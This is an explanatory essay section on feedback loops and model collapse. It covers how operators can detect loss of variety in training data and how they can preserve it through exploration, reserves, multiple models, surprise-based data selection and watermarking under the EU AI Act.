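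The optimizer can still affect the control group indirectly. In many A/B tests, both algorithms train on everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how people in a control group can start to consume more recent content because the old algorithm, which still serves them, has learned from people in the other group. Friends in different groups can also influence one another's purchases. In both cases, the groups become more alike and the test understates the new algorithm's effect.

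Operators can check for this kind of interference. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) considers a marketplace that randomly divides its sellers between two ranking algorithms. The operator ranks all the sellers with one of the algorithms and compares the two groups' average positions. Because the division was random, a clear difference suggests that the experiment has changed the data behind the rankings. Another check, mentioned in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), uses a staged roll-out. If the control group's behaviour changes each time the operator extends the new system to more users, it isn't isolated from that system.

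Training models on separate data allows a cleaner test, as in Google's short-video experiment. *PIE* (2023) describes a test with four groups of users on Facebook Watch, a video service. The groups differed in whether about 6 percent of the videos they saw were exploratory, and in whether their model had trained on data from exploratory videos. To keep the two training sets the same size, the researchers removed some ordinary data from the set that included exploration. This design separates the effect of showing users exploratory videos from the effect of training a model on the resulting data.

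*Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) reports a similar test on a platform with more than a billion users. The control group showed signs of a feedback loop among active users, because the system could better predict which topics might interest them but didn't explore those topics. The system explored more in the test group. Once the test group had a model trained only on its own data, its users replayed videos more often than the control group and skipped them about as often.

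A permanent control group has other limitations. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023), which deals with marketing messages, points out that the group must be large and is hard to keep comparable with everyone else. Analysts who consult it repeatedly while adjusting the system can end up fitting the system to that group's quirks. Comparing results with the control group also measures the combined effect of all the messages, not the effect of the latest change.

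### Small random changes

An operator who can't turn the system off for any users can add a little random noise to its outputs. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) add noise to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether the next prediction changes with the noise. Because the noise is random, it can affect later predictions only through feedback. Their example is a search engine that promotes results it classifies as news. Promoted results get more clicks, which make the classifier even more likely to label them as news.

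If raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β, the operator can estimate β as the covariance between tomorrow's predictions and the noise, divided by the variance of the noise. The standard error is about

s / (σ√n),

where s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, σ is that of the noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.03. The operator would probably detect a β of 0.1 but not one of 0.02. Halving the noise means that the operator needs four times as many cases. Today's prediction can also help, since it explains part of the variation in tomorrow's. If it explains three-quarters of the variance, the standard error halves.

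The operator can use this method without knowing how the feedback travels, which is useful when many models feed into one another. In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier and used half of them to simulate feedback over five periods. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. It was also accurate in six other simulations, including one with no feedback. Because these tests were all simulations, they don't show how well the method detects feedback from real users.

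The method can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount. It could also miss slow changes, because noise that differs from day to day won't reproduce the effect of a year of consistent recommendations. The feedback it does detect may not reduce variety.

### How much recent data reveal

Operators can look for lost information without running an experiment by calculating how precisely the latest data alone would determine each parameter of the model. In the earlier pricing example, squared price deviations added up to 25 over 100 periods, which gave the demand slope a standard error of 0.2. If they add up to only 0.25 over the next 100 periods, the standard error from those periods alone is 2. A calculation over the whole history would still give about 0.2, so operators relying on it would miss the change.

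With several parameters, the operator also has to check combinations of them. For the café that always moves its tea and coffee prices together, suppose the squared deviations of each price add up to 25. The information matrix, which holds these sums, then has 25 in all four positions. Its eigenvalues, which measure how much information the data contain about different combinations of parameters, are 50 and 0. The café has plenty of information about the combined effect of the two prices but none about the difference between their effects, so checking each price separately would miss the problem.

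A hospital can make a similar check by counting untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. If their true risk is 40 percent, an estimate from 100 untreated patients has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while an estimate from four has a standard error of about 24 points. Those four may also be unusual, since clinicians had some reason not to treat them. For language-model agents, the mutual-information test described earlier similarly checks whether the reasoning still depends on the prompt.

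These calculations show that information is missing but not why. They also assume that the model has the right form, so they can't detect an influence that the model leaves out.

### Rare cases and a frozen reference set

Tail coverage has to be measured against a fixed list of rare cases. Suppose a recommender stops suggesting 10 percent of its remaining rare songs each year. Measured against a list made before launch, coverage falls to 90 percent after one year, 81 percent after two, and 73 percent after three. If the operator instead replaces the list each year with the rare songs suggested the year before, measured coverage is 90 percent every year, which hides the continuing decline.

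The categories also need to be narrow enough to reveal losses within a broader category. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of T-shirts and bags. Bags made up 20 percent of the real pictures. In each round, the researchers slightly altered the generated pictures, which made some T-shirts look like bags and some bags less typical. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share, compared with 82 percent without the alterations.

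Detecting rare cases also requires large samples. An operator needs about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that appears once in 10,000. Even with a sample that large, a frozen set lacks cases that arose after it was frozen, and it may include cases that have disappeared for good reasons, such as products that nobody makes any more.

### Changes in trend at model releases

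If variety starts to fall just as a company releases a new model, the model may be responsible. Checking for this requires only dated records and release dates. Qiu and colleagues tried it on the WildChat conversations, with mixed results. The method can mislead if the company redesigns the product at the same time, and it can miss a gradual effect that leaves no visible break. Frequent releases also produce false alarms. A company that tests 12 releases a year at the 5 percent significance level has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one break by luck, if the tests are independent. Releasing a model on different dates in different countries would provide better evidence, because people still waiting for it could serve as a temporary control group.

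### How far a platform can move its users

A platform with little influence over people can't make their behaviour much more uniform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this influence as the largest average change in behaviour that a company could cause:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is user u's current behaviour, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the company made change f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, for example in minutes of viewing or the probability of a click, and E is the average over chance. Because P is the largest possible effect, measuring the effect of any single change gives a lower limit on P.

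Hardt and colleagues applied this idea to earlier research on search advertising. Showing an advertisement in first place instead of second raised clicks per showing by 0.0048, an increase of about 21 percent over the average for second place. To treat this as a lower limit on the search engine's power, they had to assume that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured Google's influence without Google's cooperation. The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, adding a delay of about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Swapping the top two results reduced the original top result's share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Swapping it with the third result reduced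 its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, being second, below the box and advertisements, reduced clicks by 66 percent compared with being first without them.

Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average, so clicks alone could seem to support several different rankings. Google's order still seemed to reflect relevance, because its top-ranked result received more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed first.

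The experiment was inspired by a European competition case in which the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the results to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They assume that 80 percent of the site's search traffic comes from Google, that 70 percent of this arrives while the site is in the top two results, and that the average loss is 80 percent of the measured 66 percent. Their estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent. The traffic shares are assumptions, though the Commission reported that Google supplied up to 82 percent of traffic to such sites in 2012.

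The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so they may not represent all users. The experiment measured immediate clicks, not lasting changes in habits. Hardt and colleagues caution that performative power is different from harm. A loop can also exist when performative power is low. For example, a bank gets no repayment data on applicants it rejects, even if the rejections change nobody's behaviour.

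### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

Developers would ideally learn that a training loop is dangerous before running it many times. Zhang, Du and Luhan forecast the risk that a rare type of output will fall below half its original share after six rounds. In their experiments, each round used 128 examples, some real and some generated by the previous model.

The six-round forecast combines two parts. The first uses probability theory to calculate how many rare examples each training set is likely to contain. For instance, if 5 percent of the real data are rare, a sample of 40 real examples contains no rare ones 13 percent of the time. The second estimates how a model responds to a given number of rare examples by training many separate models for one generation each. Despite the paper's title, the method also needs some short trial runs of several generations to supply realistic training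 data.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full loops to test them. For nine of ten small models, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. In one setting with a diffusion model, they compared two ways of adding noise with the same average variance. They forecast a 25.6 percent risk when they added a little noise to every generated example, and a 50.2 percent risk when they added more noise to a quarter of them. The observed risks were 26.4 and 52.4 percent.

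The tenth model, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, had an error of 16.4 points. Its output kept drifting in later rounds, and data from single generations couldn't predict that drift. The researchers designed a check for such drift and tried it on five other models. The check classified four as stable, but forecasts met every accuracy criterion for only two of those four.

In the T-shirt and bag experiment, the average error over four settings was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 points when assuming that each model copies the proportions in its training data. But a forecast based on models trained without altered pictures put the risk at 9 percent when it was actually 35 percent, so developers have to repeat the measurements whenever the process changes. One version of the method used 5,694 training runs for small image models, which is less than a third as many as a less accurate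 alternative used but far too many for a large language model.

### Screening training text

Developers can also check text for signs of AI writing before they train on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, introduced a tool for this. It scores a whole collection of documents on the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI-written text tends to score lower on all three. The tool compares the scores with those of text from before chatbots became common:

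s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f contains the three scores, μ contains their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the scores were unrelated and lay 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, s would be 3.

Myakala and colleagues set the alarm threshold to give false alarms on 5 percent of clean text. When they set it using a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the actual rate was between 4.4 and 6.7 percent, depending on the type of text. A simpler method gave rates of up to 21 percent. However, most of the legal, medical and encyclopedic text came from templates, so real documents could produce different rates.

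In tests with text from four small language models, the AUC for telling generated documents from clean ones ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, with only 12 documents of each kind per test. The combined score may not be worth the extra work, because vocabulary alone was better at ranking collections by how much artificial text they contained (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.93). But the artificial text in that ranking test was very repetitive, which made vocabulary an easy clue. The tests did not include text from repeated rounds of training or a comparison with existing detectors.

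Myakala and colleagues also did not show that screening improves a model. The artificial text in their small training test did no measurable damage, so removing it brought no benefit. When they removed the most suspicious 75 percent of the data, they removed genuine facts too, and the model recalled those facts less well. They warn that screening might also wrongly flag plain-language texts and writing by non-native speakers. A developer who deleted such texts would reduce the variety that the screening was meant to protect.

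### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside a company can observe what its system produces and how people respond. They can ask a chatbot the same questions after every release, compare the answers with a fixed reference set and look for sudden changes. They can also rearrange what volunteers see, as the browser experiment did. They have to keep the changes small because people may notice worse results. During the European Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing ended after one week for this reason.

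Outsiders usually can't see which responses a company later uses for training. The company has those records, and it can keep a control group away from the system, add noise to the system's predictions, or calculate how much the latest data reveal. Outsiders can run the training loop themselves with openly released models, but this shows what could happen, not what happened inside a company. The paired training runs described earlier, with and without the affected data, also normally require the company's data and computers.

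## How to keep the training data varied, and what it costs

Most ways of keeping training data varied require giving something up now for better learning later. An operator can try more options, limit how heavily the system favours a few of them, keep some old data, bring in data from outside the feedback loop, or use several different models instead of one.

Exploration has the strongest evidence behind it, and Google's exploration experiments are the best evidence that it helps in a working product. The operator must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, but can often calculate the resulting loss in advance. In the earlier pricing example, exploration cost a small fraction of what a seller lost by being stuck at the wrong price.

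A cap limits the share any one option can take. Suppose a music service earns 10 cents when it recommends its most popular song and 9 cents when it recommends any other. If it limits the popular song to 60 percent of recommendations, it earns 9.6 cents on average, a loss of 4 percent, but collects far more data on other songs. If the other songs earned only 2 cents, the same cap would reduce earnings by 32 percent. Optimum contribution selection similarly caps kinship among breeding animals, and the best evidence for it comes from simulated herds.

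Entropy bonuses and similar methods help keep language models' outputs varied. They can lower the success rate of a single attempt, but in several experiments they raised scores on maths tests. Like caps, they work best when applied before variety disappears.

### Reserves and outside data

A reserve is a kind of insurance that is usually cheap to keep, but its owner can't know in advance whether it will be useful. The best evidence for keeping one comes from the 1970 corn blight, after which seed firms went back to older stocks.

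For language models, the equivalent is text written before chatbots. Developers already hold much of it, and the experiments on accumulating real data suggest that keeping it in the training data prevents much of the damage from generated text. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found evidence in published descriptions of early GPT and Phi models that their makers reused datasets from one version to the next. Companies have disclosed much less about their training data since 2023.

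But an archive is finite and gets older. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has 17 trillion tokens of high-quality human text and adds 4 to 5 percent a year, or about 0.7 to 0.85 trillion tokens. Reusing the same archive also doesn't teach a model what the archive lacks. Vu and colleagues trained two small Llama models on a shared collection of books, adding science questions for one and school maths for the other. They then updated both models for 15 generations on the same human data. The science model's loss barely changed on science but rose from 2.0 to 2.5 on maths.

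New data from outside the loop can fill such gaps, but it costs more because someone has to pay writers, run a trial or show some users random recommendations. Researchers disagree about how much outside data a generative model needs, partly because they define collapse differently.

Outside data can sometimes come from other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) presents a theory in which a model avoids collapse if it learns only from "stable" sources, even if all its data are synthetic, but eventually collapses if any of its sources is unstable. A developer who buys generated data should therefore find out what the model that produced it was trained on.

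### Dividing the data among several models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West tested whether several models, each trained on part of a dataset, would resist collapse better than one model trained on all of it. They randomly divided about 0.8 million tokens from Wikipedia articles into equal parts, without overlap, among one, two, four or 16 models, so each model in the group of 16 received only 50,000 tokens. The models in each group began as identical copies of a small language model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2.

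After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its own part of the data. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models again and trained them on it. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured each model's perplexity on real articles that none of them had trained on. Every group used the same total amount of data and computing.

A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2, but then it deteriorated sharply. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models had the lowest average with both types. The group of 16 started badly and improved, but not enough to beat the group of four on average.

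Dividing the data among more models has two opposing effects, so adding models did not always help. A model learns little from its own output, which mostly repeats what it already learned, while text from a model trained on different articles can contain something new. But each additional model leaves less data for the others, so they all start out weaker. This early disadvantage matters less in a longer loop, and in a 20-round version of the experiment, the best number of models continued to rise. The best number also rose with model size. For models with about 350 million parameters, it was 16 over ten rounds, mainly because small groups of larger models collapsed more severely.

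Part of the benefit could come from giving each model less generated text, rather than from variety, because that text damages models once its quality is poor. In the best check on this explanation, Hodel and West gave every model the same data. A pair of one OPT-125m and one GPT-2 had lower perplexity than two models of the same type. In another test, two models trained on different halves of the data did better than two trained on the same half, but the first pair also had twice as much real text between them.

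Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real articles in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between groups. The best number of models changed little. It is uncertain whether the result holds for commercial models, because these models were tiny and the main experiment used beam search, which tends to remove rare material. A company that divided its data this way would also have weaker models at first, while its competitors trained on everything.

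### Models that learn from one another grow alike

Using several models does less to keep the data varied if the models converge. In their main experiment, Vu and colleagues trained a science model and a maths model, using equal parts original human data and text generated by the two models for each update. After 15 generations, the science model's loss on maths had fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, and the maths model's loss on science from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only 0.1.

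The models' answers also became more alike. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science, from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the shared books. When the models did not exchange text, similarity fell on science and maths, though it still rose to 0.59 on the books. Some of the convergence may come from both models learning the right answers.

In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the theory to networks of any size. They find that models differ less when they use one another's output, and that the size of this effect depends on the structure of the network and on how much generated data each model uses.

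Suppose two models each learn only the average of their training data. Model A's own real data average 0, model B's average 10, and half of each model's training data comes from the other model. A settles at 3.3 and B at 6.7, so two-thirds of the difference disappears. If nine-tenths of the data comes from the other model, the gap shrinks to about 0.5. It doesn't close completely because each model still has some real data of its own. If both models had the same real data, they would settle at the same average.

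### Choosing text that surprises the model

Developers often can't tell which documents are AI-written, so Gambetta and colleagues select training text without needing to know who wrote it. They pick the documents with the highest perplexity under the current model. A document's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of one half, and 40 if it gives every word a probability of one in 40.

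The researchers started with 15,000 human documents (Wikipedia articles, BBC news stories and scientific abstracts) and added 1,000 generated documents in each round. Each generated document began with a human-written passage. In every round, they scored the whole pool with the latest version of the model and trained it on the 1,000 most surprising documents. They tested four language models this way.

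When Llama 2 trained only on generated text from all three sources, its accuracy on a common-sense test fell by about 23 percent in ten rounds. With the surprise-based method, it did slightly better than a model trained on randomly chosen human documents, and it spread its predictions over more words than with any other method. The selection partly corrected itself, because training on news made news less surprising, so the method chose more abstracts in the next round.

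Generated text made up about two-fifths of the pool by the end, but never more than 3 percent of the selected documents. The method may therefore have worked largely by finding human text without needing labels. A separate test suggests that how surprising a text is also matters in itself. Gambetta and colleagues sorted generated documents into ten groups by perplexity and trained a new model on each group. Models trained on the more surprising groups showed milder signs of collapse, and the same was true for human documents.

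Text that surprises a model may just be bad text, since a page of random letters would surprise it more than any article. Gambetta and colleagues say that the highest-scoring generated documents were informative and well formed. But their pool contained no spam, scanning errors or other real noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would hold for ordinary web data. They suggest excluding documents above some maximum perplexity, though this could also exclude text in a rare dialect or unusual technical notation that a developer would want to keep.

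The researchers also tested only one practical skill, and they point out that predictable text may be useful in areas such as programming, where consistent formatting helps. The method also takes a lot of computation. The pool averaged about 20,000 documents, so the model had to score 20 for each one it trained on. The researchers propose scoring only a random subset of the pool, which would roughly halve the work in this experiment.

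### Who pays for a varied web

Developers share the web as a source of training data, so no single developer bears the full cost of making it more uniform. Suppose ten developers train on the web, and each can earn $3 million from a writing tool whose repetitive output ends up there. Each tool lowers the value of the web as training data by $1 million for every developer. A developer who releases a tool gains $3 million and loses only $1 million from it, so each is better off releasing one regardless of what the others do. But if all ten do, each gains $3 million and loses $10 million.

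Italian dairy farmers face the same problem when they choose bulls. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) compares model collapse to an epidemic in which contaminated text collections infect models, which then contaminate the collections.

Some developers have less reason than others to prevent this. A developer with a large private archive loses less when the web deteriorates. A monopolist would bear all of the harm in the example, so it would have good reason to hold back, but then everyone would rely on a single company's models.

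Hodel and West suggest that governments could require more disclosure about training data, monitor how similar models are to one another, and subsidize specialized models that learn from less common sources. They compare this to US policies that help preserve minority-owned banks. Taxpayers would pay much of the cost of the subsidies, and the experiments on small models don't show how large the benefit would be.

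### Labels and watermarks

If developers could identify AI-written text, they could leave it out of their training data. But a company that labels its output risks its own sales to help everyone who trains on the web. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark text after almost 30 percent of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks.

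A legal duty reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to comply too. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. This extra time, which the law firm Steptoe lists among the amendments that entered into force in July, has now ended, so the duty also covers older systems. Article 50(4) separately requires organizations that use AI to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

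The voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It had about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one method, which the company adapted from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. Anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

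Suppose a text contains 100 places where two words would do equally well. Text from another source would match the watermark's key at about 50 of them and almost never at 70 or more. With only ten such places, seven or more would match by chance 17 percent of the time, so a short text provides little evidence. Computer code and factual passages also carry weaker watermarks, because they have fewer places where different words would do equally well.

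These marks have serious limitations as filters for training data. Anthropic's key detects only text from Claude, its chatbot, so it could help Anthropic avoid training on its own output but not on ChatGPT's. Other developers can't freely use the key either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the text detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts detection of text watermarks to specialists because such detection is less reliable.

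Much AI text will also carry no detectable mark. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can remove the mark, and text generated before the change never had one. Six of the 19 Claude models that Anthropic lists may not mark text reliably when a user changes settings such as temperature. Tools that recognize AI text after someone has removed its mark remain optional under the code because they are considered too immature, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

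Text that expresses a person's own ideas can also carry an AI watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature in the text. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable mark, but that a translation carries one. A filter that removed every marked page could therefore discard the work of people who write in less common languages and use Claude to translate it.

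An imperfect filter can still be useful. If 30 percent of pages are AI-written, and a filter removes 60 percent of those along with 1 percent of human pages, the AI-written share falls by half, to about 15 percent. But if the human pages it removes are mostly of one unusual kind, the filter also makes the data less varied.

### Variety that teaches nothing

Adding randomness doesn't necessarily add information. Hodel and West also raised their models' sampling temperature. A temperature of 1 helped the single model slightly, but a temperature of 2 made the groups of models much worse, probably because the extra variety was mostly errors.

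A developer who optimizes a diversity score can also raise the score without gaining useful variety. Gambetta and colleagues tested a method that selected the documents with the highest word entropy. It produced the highest entropy, but the surprise-based method did better on the common-sense test and kept the model's predictions less concentrated.

The published formula for that entropy score can give repetitive text a high score, because it divides a document's entropy by the maximum possible for the number of different words in the document. One collapsed model repeated the words "The church is a" over and over. A document containing only that repetition would get a perfect score, because its four words are equally common.

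Counting models has a similar weakness. Hodel and West measured the diversity of each group by its number of equally weighted models, which made sense because they had given each model different data. If a regulator used the same measure, a company could release 16 nearly identical models under different names, and the group would count as 16 times as diverse as a single model. In Hodel and West's experiments, adding more models of the same kind did not prevent collapse.
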